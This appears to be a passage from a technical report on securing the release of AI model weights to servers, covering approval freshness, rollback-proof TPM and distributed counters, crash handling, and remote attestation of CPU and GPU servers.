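Giving an approval an expiry time requires no extra messages, and the signer can prepare the approval in advance. This method fails when a clock is wrong. A gate whose clock is a day slow will accept approvals that expired yesterday, and a pipeline administrator who controls the clock can slow it on purpose. Running the gate in a trusted execution environment may not help, because many of these environments have no trustworthy clock and take the time from the system outside.

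An approval can expire during a long check, so the gate needs a rule for which time to use. TUF records the time once, at the start of an update, so that a file cannot expire halfway through. Wang reads the clock after the gate has obtained its lock, which is stricter. The difference hardly matters for an approval that is valid for a day, but Wang's rule is safer if the gate had to wait in a queue.

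If the signer has to include a nonce from the gate, neither side needs a correct clock. But this requires an extra exchange of messages, and the gate has to store each nonce until the signer responds. *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a device that wants a certificate. The device first asks for a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes, which stays valid for 600 seconds in the document's example. The server must then match the later request to the nonce it issued, and must not treat the request as fresh if it can't.

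For a release, 40 servers would send 40 nonces, and the approvers could not sign until these had arrived. It is more practical for the approvers to sign the token once and for an automatic service to answer each nonce by confirming that approval 118 is still the latest. However, a new signature does not guarantee that the signed information is current. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have gathered the information long before it signed, and the service could likewise be reading from an old copy of its database.

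An **epoch identifier** is a value that a central distributor periodically sends to every signer and gate. The signer puts the latest value in its message, and the gate checks that this value matches the one it holds. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the gate does not have to store a separate nonce for each signer.

If the gate receives a new value before the signer does, it rejects a good approval that uses the old one. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that the gate keep a window of recent values, which must be longer if messages travel slowly or the value changes often. If delivery can take 30 minutes and the value changes every 10 minutes, the gate has to accept the last three values as well as the current one. The window also gives an attacker time to reuse an old approval, which can remain acceptable for almost two hours if the value changes hourly and the gate accepts one previous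 value.

Attackers may also interfere with the distribution of the values. If they can alter the values, they can hold every participant in one epoch indefinitely. Signing each value prevents this, and numbering the values reveals missing ones, but late messages are harder to detect.

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft still in progress, turns the idea into a message format. It calls the distributor an Epoch Bell. One type of marker is a counter that always rises, and the receiver stores the highest value it has accepted. Another is a list of values that a machine with a slow connection can receive in advance and use one at a time. A marker alone does not make a message single-use, because many participants share it, so the draft suggests adding a nonce where each exchange has to be unique. Anyone who obtains the Bell's signing key can produce markers that look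 fresh, so that key needs protection as well.

| Method | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Correct clocks at the signer and the gate | A slow clock accepts expired approvals |
| Nonce | An extra exchange and a record of each nonce | The gate cannot proceed if the signer is unreachable |
| Epoch identifier | A trusted distributor | Old approvals pass during the window, or good ones fail without it |

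The company in the example can put start and expiry times in the token. Its approvers take hours to decide, so a few minutes of clock error will not matter. The state chain makes the token single-use even if a clock is wrong. A nonce is worth the extra exchange just before a server loads a new model, because that is the most important time to check whether the approvers have changed their minds. Epoch identifiers are more useful for thousands of machines than for 40.

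### Defences from The Update Framework

An attacker who controls the network between the signing service and the servers cannot forge an approval, but he can choose which genuine messages arrive. TUF's *Security* describes three attacks that work this way. In a rollback attack, he supplies older software than the client has already seen. In a freeze attack, he keeps supplying the same version so that the client does not detect a newer one. In a mix-and-match attack, he combines files that were never available at the same time.

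TUF divides its signed information among four roles with separate keys:

- The root role lists the keys for all the roles.
- The targets role lists the digests and sizes of the files that clients may install.
- The snapshot role lists the current version number of each targets file.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement, often and automatically, that identifies the latest snapshot.

A client updates its root file first, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. To prevent rollback, it rejects any file with a lower version number than the one it has stored. Every file also has an expiry date, so a client that stops receiving new files detects the problem when its current ones expire. To prevent mixing, the client accepts only file versions that are listed together in the snapshot.

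A release gate is also vulnerable to freezing. Suppose approval 117 released a model with a dangerous fault and approval 118 replaces it. If an attacker blocks 118, each server keeps running the faulty model, and its own record shows nothing wrong. Wang points out more generally that a gate cut off from the network cannot tell whether nothing has changed or someone has revoked a permission.

The company can add the equivalent of TUF's timestamp role. Every hour, an automatic service signs a short statement, valid for two hours, that gives the number of the latest approval and the state that follows it. A server that receives a higher number than its own has missed an approval. If a server receives no new statement before the last one expires, it raises an alarm. The key for these statements has to be online, which makes it easier to steal, but a thief could use it only to prolong a freeze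 or cause false alarms, not to release a model.

Operators have to decide in advance what a server does after the alarm. If it shuts down, a fault in the statement service stops all 40 servers, but if it carries on, an attacker can keep a withdrawn model running. TUF stops the update, reports the problem and leaves further action to the operators. A reasonable compromise is to refuse new models at once but let the current one run for a fixed time while staff investigate.

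The manifest prevents an attacker from mixing parts of different releases, but only if the company approves those parts together. If the language model and the filter that screens its answers have separate approvals and number sequences, an attacker could deliver the new model and hold back the new filter. The new model and the old filter would both have valid approvals, but nobody would have tested them together. The company can either put both parts in one manifest or sign a list of the versions that belong together, as the snapshot role does.

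These checks are easy to get wrong in code. Vulners' *GHSA 66X3 6CW3 V5GJ* describes a flaw in go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, and gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Go-tuf did not check correctly for rollback in files other than the root file, so an attacker could make clients install software older than versions they already had a record of. Normal updates would not reveal such an error because their version numbers always rise. To test for it, a developer has to present an old file and confirm that the program refuses it.

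### Returning to an older model

Operators sometimes have good reason to return to an earlier model. Suppose the model from approval 118 starts giving wrong answers, and the model from approval 117 worked well for weeks. The gate will still refuse approval 117 if the operators present it again. If the gate had an exception for this case, an attacker could use it to bring back the model from approval 112.

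Returning to an older model requires a new approval, number 119, with that model's root digest. The gate's number still increases, and the record shows who decided to return and when. TUF works the same way, because its version numbers belong to the signed lists and not to the files, so a newer list may name an older file.

This need not take long, because the files, manifest and test report from approval 117 still exist and their digests have not changed. If the servers kept the weights on disk, rechecking them with parallel hashing takes about half a minute. Most of the delay comes from finding three approvers at night.

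The company can do some of that work beforehand. Once the signing service has written approval 118, it can compute the state for 119 and draft an approval to return to the older model. Two approvers can agree to the draft on the day of the launch, and the third decides only if something goes wrong. The service doesn't sign the draft before then, so there is no complete token to steal. When the company next wants to release a new model as number 119, the service discards the draft.

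Wang measured a similar trade-off, though in milliseconds. Across 4,800 file writes in a cloud service, preparing passes in advance cut the 95th-percentile delay at the final step from between 25 and 334 milliseconds, depending on how many writes ran at once, to about 10 or 11. The average time from start to finish rose because the prepared passes had to wait their turn. Preparing a return to the older model also takes time that the company usually won't get back, but it lets the company do that work before an emergency.

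The release policy has to allow the company to return to an older model. If the company added a test to its policy after approval 117, the older model may never have been put through it, and a strict signing service would refuse the request to restore that model. The policy could let approvers restore a model that was in production within the last 30 days, unless someone has withdrawn it. The approvers should also check why the company replaced the older model, because restoring it would reopen any security hole that the model released under approval 118 fixed.

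## Storing the counter so that it cannot be turned back

Suppose a gate accepts approval 118 on Monday at 10:00. The new model proves faulty, and at 16:00 the gate accepts approval 119, which returns the server to an older model. That evening someone restores the server's disk from its 08:00 snapshot, so the gate's record ends at 117 again. Approval 118 again has the right number and state digest, its signature still verifies, and it doesn't expire until Tuesday morning, so the gate loads the faulty model a second time.

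Adding another field to the token would not have prevented this. Wang acknowledges the same limit in ZeroGate, whose signed passes cannot protect a database that a hostile host restores to an earlier snapshot. Operators also restore snapshots for routine reasons, such as a failed upgrade, and may not realise that they have revived an old approval.

Encrypting the record doesn't prevent rollback, because an older encrypted copy is still genuine. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) points out that a trusted execution environment protects running code and its data but not the state saved on disk. An attacker can supply old state whenever a service restarts, and cloud services restart often because systems such as Kubernetes start and stop them automatically.

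A short expiry time limits how long an attacker can replay an approval. By default, *aiAuthZ* accepts a message only within 300 seconds of its timestamp, so an attacker who erased its list of used nonces could replay only messages from about the last five minutes. An approval valid for a day could be replayed throughout that day, or for longer if the attacker also controls the clock. The gate therefore needs a copy of its counter somewhere that restoring the disk does not affect.

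### Counters in a TPM

A Trusted Platform Module has its own permanent memory, separate from the server's disk. *NV Indexes*, by Arthur, Challener and Goldman, explains how a program can reserve part of this memory, called an NV index, as a counter. The counter holds a 64-bit number, and the only way to change it is to add one.

Each time the gate accepts an approval, it increments the TPM counter and stores the new value in its own record. At every start, it compares the recorded value with the counter. If the recorded value is lower, someone has restored an old copy of the record.

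An attacker might try to delete the counter and create it again at zero. The TPM prevents this reset by storing the highest value that any of its counters has ever had, including deleted ones, and starting new counters from there. Suppose the gate's counter stands at 5,118, the highest on that TPM. If someone deletes and recreates it, the first increment gives 5,119. This doesn't match the 5,118 in the gate's record, so the gate stops and raises an alert. The attacker has caused an outage but still can't reuse an old approval.

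Because a new counter continues from earlier ones, its value rarely equals the approval number. The gate in this example would store the difference, 5,000, in its record. It must also protect the record with a signature or authentication code made with a key that the pipeline administrator cannot use. Otherwise the administrator could write the current counter value into an old record.

The counter is safer than a TPM extend index, which replaces its value with a hash of the old value and a new input. The gate computes its state the same way, but an extend index starts from zeros whenever someone recreates it. An attacker with permission to write to it could then replay the first 117 approvals and stop there. With the counter, the gate can keep the state digest in its protected record.

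The gate also has to receive the true value. If it reads the TPM through a compromised operating system, that system can return a false number. The gate should have the TPM sign the value together with a nonce, so that nobody can substitute an earlier answer.

### A key that works at only one counter value

The TPM can enforce a counter value itself, through a command called PolicyNV. When a program creates a key in the TPM, it can attach a policy, which the TPM stores as a digest. To use the key later, the program opens a session and runs the commands that the policy requires. PolicyNV compares an index with a given value. If the comparison succeeds, the TPM updates the session's digest:

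*p*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*p*<sub>old</sub> ‖ PolicyNV ‖ *H*(*value* ‖ *offset* ‖ *operator*) ‖ *Name*)

The offset selects where in the index the comparison starts. The TPM allows the key to be used only if the session's final digest equals the one stored with the key. Arch Linux's manual page *tpm2_policynv*, for a tool that runs this command, lists the available comparisons, including equal, greater and less. In its example, an index contains the hexadecimal value AA, and a comparison with BB fails while one with AA succeeds.

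The *Name* in the formula is a hash of the index's description, including its access policy. If an attacker deletes the index and creates another with the same number but a policy they can satisfy, the new policy changes the Name, so the session's digest no longer matches and the attack fails.

A release gate could use PolicyNV to prevent old weights from being decrypted. The company encrypts the weights for approval 118 and has the server's TPM protect the decryption key under a policy that releases it only when the counter equals 5,118. When the gate accepts approval 119, the counter rises to 5,119 and the TPM no longer releases the old key, even if someone restores the whole disk. To use that model again, the company has to protect its key again under the new value. Each of the 40 servers needs its own policy because their TPM counters differ.

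This doesn't recover weights that somebody copied after decryption. The TPM checks the counter when the program runs PolicyNV, not when the program later uses the key, so a session that passed before an increment can remain usable after it. The gate should close such sessions before it accepts a new approval.

### Fuses, protected flash and firmware counters

A one-way fuse is a bit on a chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Software cannot turn back a counter made of these fuses, but every increment uses one up. A bank of 64 would last just over three days at 20 approvals a day.

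Replay-protected flash is a small area of a storage chip that accepts only authenticated writes. The chip and the processor share a secret key, and the chip keeps a count of its writes. Each write request must contain the current count and an HMAC computed with the key, so a recorded request fails if it is sent again. Replay-protected flash allows far more updates than fuses do, but anyone who extracts the key can write an old approval number back to the chip.

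Firmware developers have reduced the number of increments needed by keeping the security counter separate from the version number. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes this design in Trusted Firmware-M, which is firmware for small Arm processors. The signed part of each software image contains the counter, and developers raise it only when a release fixes a security flaw. The boot loader accepts an image if its counter is equal to or higher than the stored one, so an owner can go back to an older version unless a security fix came between the two versions.

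That rule is too loose to control model releases by itself. If approvals 117, 118 and 119 all had security counter 9, an attacker could switch between their models. But the company could add such a counter as a second limit and raise it only when it withdraws a dangerous model. 64 fuses would last 16 years at four withdrawals a year.

Ban also lists what the hardware must guarantee for such a counter. Only trusted software may increment the counter, nothing may decrease it, and its value must survive power loss for the life of the device. The counter must stop at its maximum, because if it wrapped round to zero, the device would accept every old image.

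On devices without such hardware, Trusted Firmware-M can compare a new image's counter with the one in the installed image, if the installed image is in trusted memory on the chip. If it were on external storage, an attacker could replace the image and its counter together. A server's disk has the same weakness, so a gate should not keep the only copy of its counter in a file there.

### Wear, and the trouble with SGX's counters

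Flash memory wears out. The makers of some small processors rate theirs for 10,000 writes to each page of memory. At 20 approvals a day, it lasts:

10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 days

If the software writes three times for each approval, the figure falls to 167 days. The company in the example approves about one model each working day, so at one write per approval the memory would last about 40 years. A fault could still exhaust the memory quickly. A server that writes to the counter at each start and crashes every ten seconds would reach 10,000 writes in 28 hours.

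When memory wears out, the driver may also report a successful increment even though the counter has not changed. Every later approval would then leave the counter unchanged, so an old record would pass as current. The gate should read the counter back after each increment and refuse to load the model unless the value has risen by exactly one.

Some TPMs reject frequent writes to limit wear. For programs that count quickly, Arthur and colleagues describe a hybrid counter, which keeps its latest value in ordinary memory and saves it only after a certain number of increments. If the power fails, the counter restarts at the highest value it could have reached, so it may skip numbers but never repeats one. A gate that requires an exact match would treat the skip as an attack, so an ordinary TPM counter is better for 20 approvals a day.

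The counter service that came with Intel's SGX, which creates trusted execution environments called enclaves, was slow and wore out its memory, though it once seemed a simpler answer. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured increments at 80 to 250 milliseconds and reads at 60 to 140, depending on the machine. The memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. A program that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in about three days, and one that did so every minute would take two years.

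Neither figure would be a problem for a release gate. At 20 approvals a day, 1.05 million writes would last more than 140 years. The serious problem is that reinstalling Intel's platform software, or removing the battery on the circuit board, deleted all the counters. A pipeline administrator could reinstall the software, and a data-centre technician could remove the battery. If the gate replaced a missing counter with a new one set to zero, it would accept old approvals, so it has to treat a missing counter as an attack.

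SGX is designed to protect only what is inside the processor, but Matetic and colleagues note that the counters were stored in a separate flash chip, which the computer's startup firmware also used. After a reinstallation, the counter service also needed a connection to Intel's servers to work.

### Keeping the counter on several machines

Matetic and colleagues proposed that machines remember each other's counters. Each machine in a group runs a *rollback enclave*, which stores counters for the programs on that machine and for the other rollback enclaves. If a release gate on server A used ROTE, accepting an approval would involve these steps:

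1. The gate asks the rollback enclave on server A to increment its counter.
2. The enclave does so, and also increments a counter of its own that covers its whole table.
3. It signs its own counter and sends it to the enclaves on the other machines.
4. Each of them stores the new value and sends back an echo.
5. Once server A's enclave has enough echoes, it returns each one to its sender.
6. The sender checks the returned echo and sends a final acknowledgement.
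7. With enough acknowledgements, server A's enclave saves its new state and reports success to the gate.

The second exchange detects a machine that restarted after echoing the new value and lost it. When server A restarts, its enclave loads its saved state and requests the other machines' copies of its counter. It continues only if the saved value equals the highest value they return.

The group needs enough members to survive failures and lies. If up to *f* machines may be dishonest and up to *u* may be unreachable, its size must be:

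*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

In a group of *n* machines, of which up to *f* may be dishonest and *u* unreachable, an update waits for replies from *q* = *n* − *u* = *f* + *u* + 1 machines. Any two sets of that size share at least 2*q* − *n* = *f* + 1 members, so at least one honest machine that saw the latest update takes part in every restart. A group of four can tolerate one dishonest machine and one unreachable machine, and needs three replies. The 40 servers could tolerate 19 dishonest machines and ten unreachable ones, and would need 30 replies.

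Using many servers gives little protection if one fault affects them all. A flaw in a shared processor model could compromise all 40 at once. Matetic and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can defeat ROTE by resetting the entire group to its initial state. One administrator might be able to do this, so some members should have different administrators. An empty group should also refuse every model until the approvers have signed a starting number.

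Updates took one to two milliseconds on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds for groups spread over distant sites. Both are short compared with the half-minute or more that the gate takes to hash 140 GB.

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) offers the same protection as a cloud service. It keeps an append-only ledger in ordinary storage that survives crashes, and a small program in a trusted execution environment tracks the ledger's state. A gate could append its record of approval 118 and wait for confirmation before loading the model. After a restart, the gate would send a nonce, ask for the latest entry and compare that entry with the record on its disk.

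Nimble runs several copies of the trusted program so that the service continues when a minority of them fail. This is the case *f* = 0 in the formula above, so three copies tolerate one failure and five tolerate two. Because this case makes no allowance for compromised copies, two majorities may have only one member in common, and an attacker who broke into that copy could hide the latest entry. Nimble relies on the trusted execution environments to prevent this. Angel and colleagues report a latency of 30 milliseconds with Microsoft's Azure Table for storage.

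The company's signing service already records the latest approval number outside the 40 servers. In Monday's example, if the gate had requested that number from the service and included a nonce, the reply would have shown that approval 119 existed. A TPM counter on each server adds protection when the signing service is unreachable. Because the gates would rely on the service, its database needs the strongest protection. If someone restores an old copy, the service may issue a second approval 118 and report it to every gate as the latest. A replicated ledger is more useful for this database than for the servers.

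### Crashes between recording and loading

The gate now has to update two stores, its record on disk and its hardware counter, and no database transaction covers both. A crash can happen between any two steps.

Loading the model first would again leave the token reusable after a crash. If the gate increments the counter first, a crash before the disk write leaves the counter at 118 and the disk at 117. The gate can't distinguish this from a restored snapshot, so it must refuse to continue. ROTE uses this order. The application saves its new state only after the group has accepted the new counter, and it halts at the next start if the two don't match.

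The gate can avoid this by writing its record, then incrementing the counter, then loading the model. The table shows what the gate may find when it restarts, with the hardware counter converted to an approval number.

| Record on disk | Hardware counter | Likely cause | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 118 | Normal restart, or a crash before loading | Load the model named in the receipt |
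| 118 | 117 | Crash before the increment | Check the expiry time, increment the counter, then load |
| 117 | 118 | Someone restored an old record | Load nothing and fetch approval 118 |
| 118 | No counter | Deleted counter or replaced chip | Load nothing and call the staff |

The second row includes an expiry check because an attacker could crash the server at that point, keep it off for months and then let it finish. If approval 118 has expired by then, the gate adds it to the state chain without loading the model.

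Wang tested the first row by killing a program after the gate had recorded an approval but before the program had acted on it. The record survived, and the gate rejected a second attempt to use the pass. The test controller then retrieved the original request and completed it within the pass's five-minute lifetime. A release gate should likewise keep the full request until the model is running, or a crash will waste an approval and three people's time. Wang warns that killing a program is a weaker test than cutting the power, because a disk may report that it has saved data when it has not.

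If Trusted Firmware-M's boot loader can return to the previous image after a faulty update, Ban recommends raising the counter only after the new software has passed a health check. Until then, the boot loader still accepts the old image, so an attacker could load it too. A release gate doesn't need this delay because returning to an older model requires a new approval with a higher number.

Operators sometimes have to restore a damaged database from a backup. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier defences for treating every rollback as malicious, which blocks such recovery. Their framework, Rebound, permits rollbacks of programs, configuration and data when a policy authorises them. A release gate does not need such an exception for its own record. After a restoration, it can bring the record up to date from the stored approvals,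 as it would after missing an approval, and continue once the record matches the hardware counter.

### Two requests at the same moment

The gate's lock works only within one server. When several machines share a record, they can use compare-and-swap. The gate sends the shared store the value it expects to find and a new value. The store makes the change only if the current value equals the expected one, and no other operation on the record can happen between the comparison and the change. If two gates both try to replace 117 with 118, one succeeds and the store refuses the other.

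This operation also works for an approval that any two of the 40 servers may use. The store starts with two remaining uses, and each gate replaces 2 with 1 or 1 with 0. Checking for a used nonce is simpler. *aiAuthZ* stores a nonce only if it is absent, in one indivisible step, and lets the entry expire later. A release gate must keep the entry at least until the token expires.

If the store changes the counter from 117 to 118 but the confirmation never reaches the gate, the gate tries again and is refused, even though its first attempt worked. The store should therefore keep an identifier for the request along with the number, so that the gate can recognise its own change.

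The store must also confirm a change only after enough copies have saved it. Suppose the main database confirms that the counter is now 118, then fails before sending the change to its standby. The standby takes over with the counter still at 117, so the approval can be used again even though nobody attacked the system.

TPM counters do not support compare-and-swap, because the increment command takes no expected value. If two gate processes each read 5,117 and then increment, the counter ends at 5,119 and matches neither process's record. Only one gate process on each server should control the counter.

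### Cloned machines and replaced chips

Many servers are virtual machines, and an administrator can copy a virtual machine's state in a snapshot while it runs. A virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip, and the host stores the virtual TPM's memory in a file. If a snapshot includes that file, restoring the snapshot turns back the counter along with the disk. A virtual TPM therefore protects the gate from an intruder inside the virtual machine but not from whoever controls the host.

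Copying also makes an attack possible without restoring a snapshot. Matetic and colleagues describe an attacker who starts two instances of the same enclave, sends updates to one and sends queries to the other. If someone clones a gate just before approval 119, one copy can accept 119 while the other stays at 118 and keeps running the withdrawn model, even though each copy's record is internally consistent.

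Fernandez and Brito (2023) limit the number of running copies with leases, which are permissions that expire unless renewed. If the lease service grants only one lease per gate, a clone cannot start while the original holds it. With a 60-second lease, a replacement for a crashed server might have to wait a minute, and a paused copy could resume with an expired lease unless it checks the time. The gate should also identify itself with a key in a physical TPM, which a copy on another machine would not have.

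Replacing a failed TPM is harder than replacing a disk, because the new chip's counter doesn't continue from the old chip's count. Suppose the new counter first reads 41 when the latest approval is 118. The approvers can sign a replacement record that names both chips and sets the difference between the approval number and the new counter to 77, and the gate then continues from approval 118. The company should remove the old chip's key from its list of permitted hosts at the same time, in case the chip still works.

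The procedure must not let anyone use a second TPM to bypass the first. Arthur and colleagues note that an index with the same Name can exist on several TPMs, because the Name describes the index and not the chip. If the company allowed the TPM to duplicate the key that protects its old weights, someone with permission to write to the index could move the key to a chip with a lower counter and satisfy the key's policy again. The company should mark the key as bound to one TPM.

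Another approach has the programs that use a service remember its latest state. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes how these programs can together detect when the service returns to an old state or shows them different histories. Unlike a counter in one chip, this protection survives a move to new hardware. In tests, a protected database ran at 72% to 98% of the rate of one that used SGX alone. A company could have its monitoring program and the other 39 servers remember each gate's latest state in this way, though they would detect a rollback only when they next communicated with that gate.

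### Counters that restart with the machine

Some security counters are meant to restart. In the MITRE framework, every report about a server's condition has a number, and the verifier rejects any report whose number is not higher than the last. Spina and colleagues let a reboot reset this counter, but the verifier must then discard all trust from the earlier session and require complete new host attestation before it accepts the server.

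This is safe for reports because each one describes only the current session, so the verifier can discard the old ones. But once the gate has used approval 118, it must reject that approval even after a reboot. If the approval counter also restarted, anyone who could reboot the server could reuse the old token.

A new host attestation should include the TPM's signed counter value. Without that value, it could show that the server had started the correct gate software but would not reveal an empty counter, which would let the software accept approval 118 again. The verifier can compare the counter value with the signing service's latest approval, allowing for the recorded difference, before it lets the server load a model.

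## Checking the machine that will run the model

Whoever controls the server can change the gate program. A pipeline administrator could replace the digest comparison with code that always returns "approved". The altered gate would then accept any token, write a normal receipt, increment the counter and report that the server is running the model from approval 118. Querying the gate would not expose the change, because the altered program can return the same responses as the original. The company needs evidence from a part of the machine that the administrator cannot rewrite, and it has to check that evidence on a different machine.

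### Secure boot and measured boot

When a server starts, its firmware runs first and starts a boot loader. The boot loader starts the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts ordinary programs such as the gate. An attacker who alters one of these programs can also alter everything that starts after it.

With secure boot, each program that runs at startup verifies the signature on the next one and refuses to start it if the signature is missing or wrong. But an old boot loader with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so secure boot will start it unless someone has revoked that version. The checks also happen entirely on the server, so the company cannot tell from outside whether an administrator has switched secure boot off.

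Measured boot records the software a server starts but doesn't block any of it. Each program hashes the next one before starting it and sends the digest to the TPM, which keeps a record that later software cannot erase. The firmware also records whether secure boot was on, so the company can check that setting as well as which versions ran. A server that runs a release gate should use both secure boot and measured boot.

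Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on other components for the measurements it records. Nothing measures the first program to run, so the manufacturer has to protect it, for example by putting it in read-only memory. If the kernel measures nothing, the TPM's record contains no information about the gate. Linux can continue the record with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes programs as the kernel loads them. The company should also have IMA measure the gate's settings and its list of permitted signers, because an attacker can add a key to that list without changing the gate program.

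### How a measurement register works

The TPM keeps the record in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only supply a measurement, which the TPM adds by the same rule as the gate's state chain:

*PCR*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*PCR*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *measurement*)

Suppose a register starts at zero and receives the digests of the firmware, boot loader, kernel and gate in turn. Real digests are too long to follow by eye, so the table uses small numbers as measurements and replaces the hash function with simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. In the last column, someone has altered the boot loader, which changes its measurement from 45 to 46.

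| Program | Measurement | Register, normal start | Register, altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 or 46 | 68 | 69 |
| Kernel | 30 | 31 | 41 |
| Gate | 8 | 27 | 30 |

The kernel and gate are the same in both columns, but the final values differ. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the kernel's measurement arrived before the boot loader's, the normal start would end at 35.

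The firmware measures the boot loader before starting it, so an altered boot loader runs too late to prevent that measurement. It can still send false measurements of later programs. In the toy arithmetic, it could hide the change by sending a measurement of 5 for the gate, which brings the register back to 27. With SHA-256, finding such a measurement is infeasible. The attacker could clear the register only by restarting the machine, and the firmware would then measure the boot loader again.

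### One remote check

Birkholz and colleagues define the roles in remote attestation, which map onto the example company as follows.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | One of the 40 servers |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and signs a result | A separate attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The load balancer, which distributes users' requests among the servers |
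| Endorser | Confirms that the hardware can produce sound evidence | The TPM's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The firmware supplier and the team that builds the gate |

The verifier and the relying party also each have an owner who sets its policy. The company should not let the pipeline administrator set either policy.

Suppose server 7 has restarted and is ready for work. The check then runs like this:

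1. The verifier sends a fresh nonce and names the registers it wants to see.
2. The server's TPM signs those registers and the nonce together, which produces a quote. The server returns the quote with its event log, a list of the measurements and the programs they describe.
3. The verifier traces the certificate for the TPM's signing key to the manufacturer, then checks the quote's signature and nonce.
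4. It recomputes the registers from the log. The log is an ordinary file that anyone on the server could edit, but an edited log no longer produces the signed values.
5. It compares the entries in the log with its reference values.
6. It signs a result, and the load balancer starts to send requests to server 7.

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe a workflow of this type for network equipment in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. The IETF working-group draft *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022) defines a message for requesting signed registers and supports retrieval of the firmware and IMA logs.

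The manufacturer's certificate shows that a TPM is genuine, but an attacker can buy a genuine TPM. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same maker. The verifier therefore also needs a list of the TPM keys in the company's 40 servers.

The result can reach the load balancer in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server gets its result from the verifier and presents it to the load balancer, possibly more than once. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the load balancer, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. A passport still works during a short verifier outage, but the load balancer may be relying on an old result. A passport that expires after a few minutes is a sensible compromise for the example company.

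An attacker who controls the verifier can make it approve any server, so the verifier needs checking too. Birkholz and colleagues suggest a stronger arrangement in which the load balancer requires evidence from the verifier before accepting its results. Spina and colleagues recommend that this evidence include a digest of the verifier's policy, because a verifier with unaltered software but a tampered policy would still sign false results.

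### Servers with a confidential processor and GPU

Some processors can run a whole virtual machine as a trusted execution environment. They encrypt its memory and sign a report on the software it started with, the firmware version and whether debugging is switched off. However, most of a large model's computation happens on a GPU, which the processor's report does not describe. NVIDIA's H100 signs its own report with a separate key. The report covers the GPU's firmware and driver versions and whether its memory protection is on.

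If the verifier checks the reports separately, an attacker can combine a good processor report from server 7 with a good GPU report from server 8. Both signatures are genuine, yet the model may be running on a third GPU with no protection.

Spina and colleagues bind the reports through their nonces. The GPU's nonce must be computed from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's challenge *n* and a digest of the connection's public key *P*. One way to do this would be:

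*n*<sub>GPU</sub> = *H*("GPU" ‖ *n* ‖ *H*(*P*))

The verifier can compute *n*<sub>GPU</sub> itself and reject any GPU report that contains a different value. This rules out reports from an earlier session or for a different challenge.

A shared nonce does not prove that the processor and GPU are in the same server, because an attacker could send *n*<sub>GPU</sub> to a GPU elsewhere and collect the answer. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stronger pattern for devices with several parts, in which one part, the lead attester, collects the others' evidence and signs a statement about the layout of the whole device. In a GPU server, the protected virtual machine can be the lead attester. Its measured software opens an encrypted connection to the GPU, checks that the key for that connection belongs to the GPU in the report, and includes the GPU's identity in its own evidence.

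A server with eight GPUs needs eight GPU reports, and Spina and colleagues reject the whole server if any report fails. They also require the server to publish its total number of GPUs, because otherwise someone could leave out the report from a bad one. If all 40 servers had eight GPUs and reported every minute, the verifier would receive 320 GPU reports a minute, or 460,800 a day.

The two reports may also depend on different organisations. The company might check the processor's report directly against the manufacturer's root certificate but receive the GPU's result as a signed token from an online service. The company then has to trust whoever runs that service, because an intruder there could approve a faulty GPU. The framework requires systems to disclose which kind of verification each piece of evidence relies on, so that the relying party can decide what to accept.

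### An experiment with a model measurement

A quote normally describes firmware and programs. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested whether it could also cover a model and an action the model had taken. Sokolov starts from signed records of what an AI agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. The agent's own software writes these records, so they can have valid signatures even if the operator has swapped the model.

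The experiment ran on one workstation with swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM. A simulated boot put measurements into registers 0 to 3, with register 3 representing the model. Sokolov made an artificial action record, hashed its outcome and combined that digest with a fresh nonce. The emulated TPM included the combination in a signed quote. A small verifier program checked the signature and nonce, and compared the registers with values recorded from a good state.

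| Test | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Attested |
| B | Put a different digest in register 3, to represent another model | Contested |
| C | Presented the quote from test A in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| Binding | Presented a forged outcome with the quote from test A | Rejected |

In test B the action record still appeared properly authorised, and only the register showed a discrepancy. A release gate likewise needs to detect when a valid approval accompanies the wrong model.

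All four verdicts follow from the design, and Sokolov presents them as showing that the parts fit together. The tests used an emulated TPM, which gives no hardware protection. The verifier did not check manufacturers' certificates, and the action record did not come from a real agent. Test C tested the "Expired" verdict only with a reused quote, although the verdict is also meant to apply to lapsed certificates and reference values.

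The most serious caveat for a release gate is that register 3 never held a model's digest. Sokolov put a labelled stand-in digest there and changed it for test B. The experiment therefore skipped the step in which software hashes the weights and then loads those same bytes. On a compromised server, an attacker could send the TPM the approved model's digest and load a different model, and the quote would pass every check. The kernel can prevent this by measuring the gate before the gate measures the model. The quote then shows that the unaltered gate started, and that gate sends the true digest.

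A register also keeps every measurement until the server restarts. If a server loads the model from approval 117 and then the one from 118, the register reflects both, and the verifier needs the event log to see which was loaded last. The log does not prove that the gate has removed the first model from memory.

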